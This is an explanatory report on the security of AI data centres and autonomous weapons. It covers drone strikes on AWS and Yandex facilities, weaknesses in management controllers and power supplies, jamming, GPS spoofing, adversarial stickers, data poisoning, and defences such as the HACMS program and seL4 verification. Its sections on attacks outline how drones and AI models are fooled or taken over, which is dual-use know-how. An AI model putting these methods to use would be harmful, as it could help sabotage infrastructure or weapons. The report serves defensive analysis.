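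Management controllers make such changes easier because they can install firmware and control how a server starts. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in the controllers' firmware and nine working attacks they built as tests. Attackers have also exploited a flaw of this kind in practice. According to Cybersecurity News, the US government's list of exploited flaws includes CVE-2024-54085, which lets an outsider bypass the login on a widely used controller. Accelerators that hide their data from the host would limit what an intruder could read, but the intruder could still switch the server off.

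Some attacks on accelerators have worked in laboratories. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which rapid, repeated access to one part of a graphics processor's memory changed data stored nearby, making AI models substantially less accurate. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that if a shared accelerator does not clear its memory properly, one customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

Engineers could easily mistake this kind of sabotage for a hardware fault. Many defective chips get through factory testing and occasionally produce a wrong answer without any error message, and the largest AI data centres have hardware failures every day, sometimes every hour.

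### The data centre as a physical plant

An AI data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so its chips must slow down or stop soon after the cooling fails. Power comes from the grid through transformers and uninterruptible power supplies, which are large battery systems that keep the servers running until generators start. Pumps, chillers and fans remove the heat. Small industrial computers control most of this equipment, and operators often manage them over a network. An attacker who gains access to those computers can stop a training run without accessing the servers.

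Researchers have demonstrated part of such an attack. In a talk listed by SANS, a security-training organisation, they describe how a chain of flaws in the network card of a popular uninterruptible power supply let them take over the supply and shut down servers remotely. TechRadar reports flaws in cooling and power equipment from Trane and Vertiv, and both companies helped to fix them before publication. There seems to be no public case of criminals or spies stopping an AI data centre in this way.

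Tampering before installation is also mostly conjecture so far. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, warns that an adversary could put backdoors into cables, cooling or power systems before they reach the site. It describes parts made in China as especially risky and calls on governments to find out which ones data centres depend on. A state that controls the supply of a part could also stop selling it.

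Technicians, guards and contractors need access to the building, and many of them work for outside companies. Someone who services the pumps may never log in to a server but can still do a lot of damage. Checks on laboratory researchers would not cover these people, and an AI system that monitors the computer network would not detect a person closing a valve by hand.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

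In early March 2026, just after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing near the third, in Bahrain, had damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

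The disruption looked limited at first but grew much worse. AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and became unavailable. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore access in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company as saying the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes some customers' data as permanently lost.

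Iranian state media said that a later cruise-missile strike had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. AWS has confirmed only severe damage there.

The zones failed to protect each other because an enemy can attack all of them in the same war. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing at least two would be about

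3 × 0.01² = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

That is a good way to plan for fires and broken transformers, but it is almost no help in planning for an attacker who deliberately targets the region with thousands of drones.

Digital protections such as encryption could neither prevent nor repair the physical damage, and AP notes that the fences, guards and cameras at such sites are there to stop intruders, not missiles. Copies of data in other regions did help. AWS said that most customers had resumed operations elsewhere from backups or from data that remained accessible. A laboratory that backs up its model weights this way creates another copy that could be stolen, though it can encrypt the copy and store the key elsewhere.

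Backups are of little use without chips to run them on. The facilities in the Gulf were ordinary cloud data centres, and those built for AI tend to be much larger and more expensive, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. It cites an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. A customer who lost a site of that size could not expect to find as many spare chips elsewhere.

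### Strikes in Russia and Ukraine

Attacks on data centres have since spread. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* explains that in October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three sites belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia chips, which Russia will find hard to replace because of restrictions on advanced chips, according to Mint's *Decoded*. The effect on Russian AI is still uncertain, but states are now bombing data centres, a step that advocates of deterrence by sabotage had listed as a last resort.

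A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a data centre in Kyiv that belonged to the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. A hosting company can reserve backup capacity fairly cheaply because websites run on ordinary servers, but reserving a second frontier training cluster would cost many billions of dollars.

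Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, and use radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect approaching drones. Radio sensors may miss some newer drones, which do not transmit a radio control signal. Stopping a drone is harder than detecting it, because aviation law generally forbids companies from jamming drones or shooting them down without permission. The Emirates are considering underground and more widely dispersed sites, which would cost more.

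### What present standards leave out

FAI compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It found the standards effective for the ordinary systems they were written for, but AI training breaks several of their assumptions. For example, most monitoring focuses on traffic entering and leaving a network, whereas a training cluster moves enormous amounts of data between its own chips, often too fast to inspect. The standards also pay too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training in order to recover from crashes. These copies are portable and could be stolen.

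Management controllers are another weak point, because a compromise of one can spread across a whole cluster. FAI wants operators to give the network connecting these controllers the highest level of protection. It also recommends stronger controls on signals that leak from equipment. Current standards rarely require such controls outside classified buildings.

Responding to an intrusion is expensive as well. If a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion and lasts five years, each day of shutdown wastes about

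$50 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $27 million

of its useful life. An operator will hesitate to disconnect everything because of one suspicious alert, or to let an AI system do so without asking. FAI lists this cost among the reasons why containment is harder in AI data centres.

IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no security standard specific to AI data centres. It proposes one that would start with current good practice and gradually rise to protection against states. FAI would rather adapt NIST's existing catalogue of controls. That would be quicker, but neither standard would provide tools for inspecting traffic between accelerators if those tools do not exist, so IAPS also asks governments to fund research.

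NIST has begun to fill the gap with Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239, published for comment in July 2026. The draft, too, concludes that AI data centres lack established standards. It recommends checking every request, even those from inside the network, verifying firmware with a tamper-resistant component, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. However, it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a related project.

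A specification from the European standards body ETSI has a similar emphasis. It sets requirements for AI computing platforms, such as isolation between customers who share an accelerator and a way to resume training after an attack. The requirements described in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* concern the computers and their data, not the power supply or the roof. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most data-centre security standards concentrate on restricting physical access, and that the industry must now start planning for attacks from the air.

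## How autonomous weapons can be attacked

Drones depend on computers, radio signals and suppliers that an enemy can attack. An attacker can deprive an autonomous weapon of information, feed it false information, copy its data or design, disable it, or redirect it to a place or target the attacker chooses. Redirecting usually takes the most access, because the attacker has to make the weapon do something specific rather than just fail.

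| Way in | Likely effect | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Jamming blinds or disables, eavesdropping copies, forged commands redirect | A transmitter or receiver within range, and usually secret keys to forge commands |
| Satellite navigation | Blinds or misleads, and sometimes redirects | A transmitter within range |
| Sensors and onboard model | Blinds or misleads | Control over what the sensors pick up, ideally with a copy of the model |
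| Mission-planning and command software | Copies, misleads, disables or redirects | A login or a software flaw on the operators' network |
| Updates and maintenance equipment | Disables or redirects, possibly a whole fleet | The key that approves updates, the developer's systems or a technician's computer |
| Foreign components | Copies or disables | A part in designing, making or delivering them |
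| People | Any of the five | Contact with an operator, a technician or a supplier's employee |

### Radio links

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a weapon uses, so that its receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, which helps a jammer near the target. In open air, the strength of the noise relative to the controller's signal is

(jammer's power ÷ controller's power) × (controller's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

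If a jammer 1 kilometre from a drone transmits at the same power as a controller 10 kilometres away, the jammer's noise reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the controller's signal. Hills, directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency all alter this figure.

Jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes, and reported at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front. Armies have responded by adapting their communication links. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russian long-range drones that carry cameras and form mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others, so jamming one connection may not cut off the group.

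An enemy may also listen to a link without interfering with it. In 2009 US officials acknowledged that Iraqi militants had recorded unencrypted video from American Predator drones using cheap commercial software. Seeing a drone's video is different from controlling the drone, though people sometimes describe the two as the same. In July 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti reported that a Russian soldier had hacked into a Ukrainian drone in real time, but the war correspondent it quoted described the soldier only as seeing through the drone's camera.

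To steer a drone by radio, an attacker has to send commands that the drone accepts as genuine. Some companies sell equipment that does this to popular commercial models, whose signals engineers have time to study. A well-encrypted military link is much harder to take over, because the attacker needs the key or a flaw in how the system uses it. Few cases of an enemy taking control of a military drone are publicly known. There may be more, since armies would keep such an ability secret, but there is no good reason to assume that they are common.

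### Satellite navigation and the RQ-170

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond timing error changes the measured distance to a satellite by that much. A jammer drowns out these very faint signals. A spoofer sends counterfeit ones, typically matching the real signals at first and then growing stronger until the receiver follows the counterfeits. The attacker can then gradually shift the receiver's calculated position.

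In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin sent false navigation signals to a small unmanned helicopter several hundred metres away at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The signals made the helicopter appear to be rising, so its autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot took over before it crashed. In 2013 the group spoofed the navigation of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The crew saw the ship apparently drifting off course and corrected for it, which took it off its true course without setting off an alarm.

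Both tests used civilian signals, which are easy to imitate because they are unencrypted, and in the yacht test the transmitter was on board. Making a helicopter descend is also much easier than making an aircraft land safely at a chosen spot.

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone, almost intact. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He said the damage to its underside occurred because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres. US officials blamed the loss of the drone on a malfunction.

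Many specialists doubted the Iranian account, because a drone of this kind would probably use encrypted military signals and could estimate its position from its own movements. The jamming might have made the drone fall back on civilian signals, but nobody outside the two governments can check this. The Texas experiments show that spoofing can redirect an aircraft under favourable conditions, but they do not show that Iran did it.

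Whatever brought the RQ-170 down, Iran obtained it and later displayed drones of a similar shape. Israel said that a drone it shot down in February 2018 was a copy of the RQ-170. A malfunction can therefore give an enemy the chance to copy a weapon without hacking it.

### Sensors and the model that interprets them

An enemy can blind an autonomous weapon's camera with smoke or a laser, or mislead it with a decoy, without access to the weapon's computers. The onboard model creates more ways to attack, because it may rely on features that a person would ignore.

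Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a trial in which eight Marines tried to approach an AI-controlled sensor without being detected. Engineers had trained the system on people walking. Two Marines somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a small fir tree, and all eight got through. This is an anecdote about one prototype, but it shows how an enemy with no technical knowledge can defeat a model by behaving unlike anything in its training data. Russia may have done something similar in 2023 by covering the wings of bombers with car tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres could make it hard for an image-recognition model to identify the aircraft.

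Making a model mistake an object for a particular other object is harder. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers that made a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. They had full access to the model and used it to calculate where the stickers should go. An enemy who recovers a crashed weapon might extract its model and do the same, which could help to mislead other weapons that use that model. A missile that approaches at high speed and combines a camera with radar would be considerably harder to fool than a road-sign classifier.

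An attacker might also set up the error much earlier by poisoning the training data, which requires access to the supply chain instead of the battlefield.

### Mission-planning and command software

Operators plan missions and give orders through software with many of the same weaknesses as office systems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed Pentagon weapons tests from 2012 to 2017. It reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could endanger their missions.

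A two-person test team broke into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see everything on their screens. A third made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The testers used fairly simple methods, such as looking up a default password on the internet.

Operators often failed to notice attacks. One team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another restarted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In one case the intrusion alarm worked, but staff had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. Known flaws also went unrepaired. On one system, contractors had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

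The review does not establish that an enemy could take over American weapons today, because most of the systems were still in development and their makers had time to fix them before deployment. GAO did not name the systems, and nothing suggests that they were mainly autonomous. Some programme officials complained that the testers received design information that a real attacker would lack. But one team had only 41 hours with a system, and the testers could not attack a contractor's network, whereas a foreign state could spend years on both.

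GAO has since found that testing has increased but progress remains uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that three of the five contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract specifies. GAO asked the Navy to issue guidance on including such requirements in contracts, and in May 2026 the Navy expected to finish it by the end of fiscal year 2028.

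GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed cybersecurity assessments before important decisions. Among programmes meant to deliver quickly, four of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments on time, compared with three of 12 the year before. The numbers are too small for the fall from 25% to 21% to mean much, but both shares are low. The figures cover only whether programmes test on schedule and don't measure how many have flaws.

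Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle of checking every user and device, including those already inside the network. Some gave the lack of a network connection as a reason, but GAO had pointed out in 2018 that attackers may also get in through a weapon's radio and radar receivers.

### The US Army's command prototype

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and its applications include drone operations. In an internal memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, said it should be treated as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access.

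BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports the memo's findings that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no record of what users did. The platform also ran outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. An intruder with this access could have read plans or perhaps altered them, although the reported findings do not include an actual intrusion.

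Anduril, the defence company leading the project, called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Its partner Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. Collins (2025), citing Breaking Defense, reports that the Army had already identified and resolved the risks.

By August 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans and reviews every application before use and has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During recent tests, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These measures would address some of the problems in the memo, but the accounts of them come from the Army and its contractors, who want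 the programme to succeed. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes NGC2 as "ready to scale", which makes independent test results more important.

### Updates, maintenance equipment and foreign parts

An attacker who can update a weapon's software can change almost anything the software controls. To do this, the attacker would need the key that signs updates, access to the developer's systems before an update is signed, or, if the weapon does not check signatures, a connection to its maintenance port. Technicians' computers are attractive targets because one may connect to many weapons.

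In 2011, malware infected ground systems at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that supported Predator and Reaper drone flights. The systems were disconnected from the internet, but the Air Force said it had found the malware on portable drives used to move information between systems. The malware was a common type that steals passwords, and the Air Force said it did not affect the flight controls, which were separate. Infecting the ground systems was therefore not enough to fly the aircraft.

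Weapons, like factory machines, can go unpatched for a long time. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons must return to particular locations to receive patches.

Foreign components can leak information, and their makers might hide backdoors in them. A feature that works as designed can also be dangerous. Drones from the Chinese company DJI, which both sides flew in Ukraine, broadcast their position and the pilot's, and a DJI receiver called AeroScope could read the signal. In 2022 Ukrainian officials accused DJI of letting Russia use the system to find Ukrainian pilots, which DJI denied. The company had said the signal was encrypted but later admitted it was not. A supplier can also disable part of a fleet without hacking. After China imposed sanctions on the American drone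 maker Skydio in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone.

### Operators and their accounts

Insiders threaten weapons as much as they threaten laboratories. In one of the Pentagon tests, the system kept out remote users but not insiders or people nearby. Someone with access to an operator's account can see where weapons are going, even if the account cannot be used to command them.

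In a widely reported case from Ukraine, hackers from the Ukrainian group Fenix broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian servicemen from mid-2025 to February 2026, with support from volunteers at InformNapalm, a group that collects open-source intelligence. They gained access to the monitoring systems of Russian drone operators and watched them around the clock. The hackers could see routes, missions and internal conversations (Timpul, *Rusia a folosit turnurile de telefonie mobilă din Belarus*), but did not control the drones (Watson, *Russland-Drohnen*). They passed what they learned to Ukrainian forces, who used it to attack command posts, launch sites and positions of Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit.

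The hackers also learned that Russia was using civilian mobile-phone towers in Belarus to keep in contact with its drones. This made the towers part of the weapon system, even though they were in a country Ukraine would be reluctant to attack.

Forsal's *Rosja odsłoniła się z nową strategią. Atak na Polskę jako test NATO* claims in a heading that hackers had taken over Russian drone systems, but the text below it describes only surveillance. All these reports rely on InformNapalm, which took part in the operation and supports Ukraine, so they do not confirm one another. Even by InformNapalm's own account, the attackers copied information but did not redirect any drones.

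### What autonomy changes

A weapon that can finish its mission without a radio link is much harder to stop by jamming, and it has no open channel through which an enemy could send forged commands in flight. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Russian attack drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, so they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

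Such a drone depends more on its camera, its stored pictures and the software that compares them. An enemy who can no longer jam the link has more reason to use smoke, decoys or misleading patterns, or to tamper with the data before launch. These attacks on perception and the supply chain may be harder to detect than jamming, because operators notice immediately when a drone loses contact, but a misled drone may carry on with every indicator normal.

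There are also fewer people who could notice an error. A pilot who steers one drone watches its video continuously, but a supervisor who divides their attention equally among 50 drones can give each only 1.2 seconds per minute. Once a drone is out of contact, nobody can watch it. Even people who are watching do not always notice errors. The yacht's crew trusted the false position on their instruments and steered off course themselves.

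Autonomy is only one response to jamming. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now controlled through a fibre-optic cable, up from about 20%. A human pilot stays in control, and the cable gives off no radio signal to jam, but it limits the drone's range and can break.

### The difference between scattered and shared failures

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise. The expected number of compromised drones is

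1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The actual number would usually be close to that, with about a 0.15% chance of exceeding 20. The army would almost certainly lose a few drones but could carry on with the rest.

Now suppose that all the drones accept updates signed with the same key, and that there is a 1% chance that an enemy obtains the key and uses it against the fleet. The expected number is still

(0.01 × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 10,

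but the army now has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 1,000.

| | Independent compromise | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number compromised | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is compromised | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all are compromised | Effectively zero | 1% |

An average therefore doesn't show the risk that matters most to a commander, which is losing many weapons at once. A country can replace ten drones, but the sudden loss of 1,000 during an invasion could decide the battle, and it would be worse if the enemy turned them on their owners. The attacker could also wait for the most damaging moment, whereas independent failures would be spread over time.

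A shared key can still be the better choice. An army can guard one key more carefully than 1,000 separate ones, and if it reduced the chance of compromise to 0.01%, the expected loss would fall to 0.1 drones. The drones may also share weaknesses that separate keys would not fix. If they all run the same model, a pattern that fools one will probably fool many of the others.

### When a hacked weapon looks like an ordered attack

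If an autonomous weapon strikes another country, the victim has to decide whether the weapon's owner ordered the attack, the weapon malfunctioned or somebody else interfered with it. The wreckage may show who built the weapon, but that does not settle who chose the target. A third party that wanted the two countries to fight would have a strong reason to exploit this uncertainty.

The owner could say that hackers were responsible, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Suppose the victim initially thinks there is a 10% chance of hacking, and expects the owner to claim hacking 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. After hearing the claim, the victim should put the chance at

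(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a denial is weak evidence if guilty and innocent governments would both make it. Records from the weapon and its command system would be more useful, but the owner may not want to hand them over because they could reveal how the weapon works. A skilled attacker might also have altered them.

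On the night of 9 September 2025, at least 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO forces shot some of them down. Russia said the drones had strayed during an attack on Ukraine, according to Timpul. InformNapalm says hacked conversations between the operators show that the flight was a deliberate test of the Belarusian phone network, in preparation for attacks on the routes that carry Western weapons to Ukraine. Forsal adds that drone numbers mentioned in the chats matched parts found in Poland and Latvia. The match connects the operators to the drones but does not prove intent, because operators would also discuss drones that had strayed by accident.

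Nobody has shown that hackers caused the flights over Poland. The dispute is still relevant because governments had to respond within hours to flights whose purpose outsiders were still debating months later. The hackers' group says it passed its findings to NATO partners that same month, but few victims would have informants in the attacker's chats.

Poland and its allies did not retaliate against Russian territory, so uncertainty does not automatically lead to war. It may even give leaders a reason to wait. Waiting would be much harder if the weapons had killed hundreds of people or appeared to be the start of a larger attack, especially if the leaders' own forces were also autonomous and could respond before anyone had worked out what happened.

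## How autonomous weapons are protected

Engineers who protect an autonomous weapon want it to obey only its own operators, and to do as little harm as possible if somebody else breaks into its systems. They have to combine several measures, because most measures can fail if another one does.

### What each protection guarantees

Command authentication stops outsiders from giving the weapon orders. The ground station adds a short code to each message, computed with a secret key, and the weapon ignores any message whose code is wrong. Messages can also carry a number that rises each time, so an enemy who records a genuine command cannot replay it later. An enemy who steals the key can still send commands that the weapon will accept.

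Signed updates help protect an autonomous weapon's software, but the weapon should also refuse old versions. A version from two years ago still has a valid signature, but it may contain flaws that the enemy has since learned about.

These checks are useless if an intruder can access the keys. In a demonstration at the hacker conference DEF CON, attackers broke into a quadcopter through its video camera, overwrote the keys that protected its command link and flew it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Separating flight control and keys from all other software prevents this, because someone who takes over the camera can then only disrupt the video.

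Cross-checking sensors helps protect against false navigation signals. A weapon can estimate its position from its own movements and compare the result with the satellite signal, but small errors in the estimate add up. If the estimate could be wrong by 1 kilometre after an hour, the software has to tolerate a disagreement of that size, and an attacker who works gradually could move the weapon almost that far off course. A camera that recognises landmarks would reduce the error.

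Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate reduce the harm from a successful attack. Geofencing software keeps the weapon inside a set area, and a timer can disarm it after a set period. The geofence relies on accurate position data, so an attacker who can fake the weapon's position may defeat both protections at once.

Operators also decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact, such as circle, return or carry on. Finally, a red team of friendly experts plays the enemy and tries to break in before a real enemy does. Red teams are good at finding flaws but cannot show that none remain.

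### The HACMS programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested several of these protections together in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The helicopter did not select targets in these tests, so the tests concern the security of an autonomous aircraft rather than a complete autonomous weapon.

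The red team had six weeks, all the documents and the source code, and began with the original vehicles. It cut off the quadcopter's operator during flight and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in outside components. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by developers of the new software.

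The researchers then rebuilt the vehicles' software using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. Testing can cover only some of a program's possible inputs. A single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and trying them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. A proof covers every value, and a computer can check each step.

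The most important verified program was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls each program's access to memory and hardware. The seL4 developers proved that its code meets its specification, and that a program running on it cannot change another program's data without permission. With a suitable configuration, the program cannot read that data either.

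This took a lot of work for a small program. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, but its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues put the work at two person-years to design and write the kernel and 11 more to prove it correct, plus nine on general tools. The helicopter's original mission computer ran 87,000 lines, so verifying them at the same rate would have taken

(87,000 ÷ 10,000) × 11 ≈ 96 person-years.

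The researchers avoided most of this by verifying only the critical parts and using seL4 to isolate them from the rest. For the quadcopter, they also wrote new flight software in a language that rules out many common memory errors. They proved that the vehicle would reject any command that was malformed or lacked valid authentication.

### What the red team could and could not do

After the first phase, the red team had another six weeks with the quadcopter and the source code, but failed to break in remotely.

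In the next phase, DARPA made the test much harder. On both aircraft, the mission computer now had two compartments. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other held an ordinary Linux operating system, which on the quadcopter ran the camera software. DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights in the Linux compartment, so the attackers started inside the aircraft's computer. They could run any program in that compartment, but in six weeks they could not get out of it or disrupt the flight. In one test they destroyed the camera software in mid-flight, and the quadcopter kept flying normally.

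The helicopter faced two further attacks in flight, with a safety pilot on board. One came from a virus on a USB device, as if a maintenance worker had plugged it in. The other came from camera software, supposedly corrupted by its supplier, that tried to divert the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed against the final version, which also had a verified geofence.

This is good evidence because the attackers had quickly compromised the original vehicles, then failed against the rebuilt ones despite having more time and much better access. The main accounts come from people who managed or built the project, but the red team consisted of professional testers. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". It tested only the rebuilt parts of each aircraft.

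### What the proofs left out

In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer, who worked on the project, said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". His claim goes further than the published work supports. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and the encryption sound. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels, through which one program learns a secret from how long another takes to run. Nobody proved a whole aircraft secure. The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from outside contact.

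Such assumptions are sometimes wrong. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers, which turn source code into programs, and found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. The researchers spent six years of processor time looking for errors that the proof excluded and found none.

Verification is also much less useful for the model that recognises targets. Vignard wrote in 2017 that there was no way to verify that a system built on artificial neural networks would perform as requested. Researchers can prove narrow facts about some networks, for example that a tiny change to one picture will not alter the network's answer. But nobody can write a complete mathematical specification of what a tank looks like under camouflage, in fog or behind a tree. The methods used in HACMS could stop an intruder from replacing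 the recognition model, but they could not stop an enemy from fooling it with a decoy.

Adoption of formal methods has been slow. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in them worldwide. DARPA says the US Air Force will bring the methods into its programme for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Supporters quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* argue that the methods cost more at first but save a lot of debugging later.

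Isolating existing flight software may be easier than replacing it. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a sealed compartment on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons and sets rules meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Its security requirements are fairly general. Weapons must have protection against tampering and "appropriate" cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After any change, engineers must retest the weapon to check that critical safety features still work.

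The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot. A weapon must keep to limits of time and place that match its commander's intentions, and stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. Operators need clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

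These requirements come from the 2023 text, which the update ordered in June 2026 may already have replaced. The order aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted human judgement. Speeding up approval by removing duplicate paperwork need not weaken security, but removing weeks of red-team testing probably would.

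An April 2026 revision of military targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

Some human control over today's weapons is only a matter of policy. An article in Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, although armed forces use them only semi-autonomously. If only a software setting prevents full autonomy, an intruder might change that setting, so designers should protect it as carefully as the trigger.

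### Guidance and testing for the AI itself

The Defense Department's July 2025 guide on AI cybersecurity provides some of the detail that the directive lacks. It lists known kinds of attack on AI, drawn largely from a public catalogue called ATLAS, and matches them to stages in a system's life and to existing security controls. A team training a model, for example, can look up which controls are relevant to poisoned data. If the team leaves out a required control, it must record the decision and track any remaining risk.

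The guide also covers AI systems that change during use, for instance through new training data. The DoD recommends reviewing a system's security category at least whenever officials renew its authorisation. The guide is mostly advice, but under the Pentagon's September 2026 software rules, teams that develop proprietary software may use only AI services developed with the guide's security requirements, MeriTalk reports.

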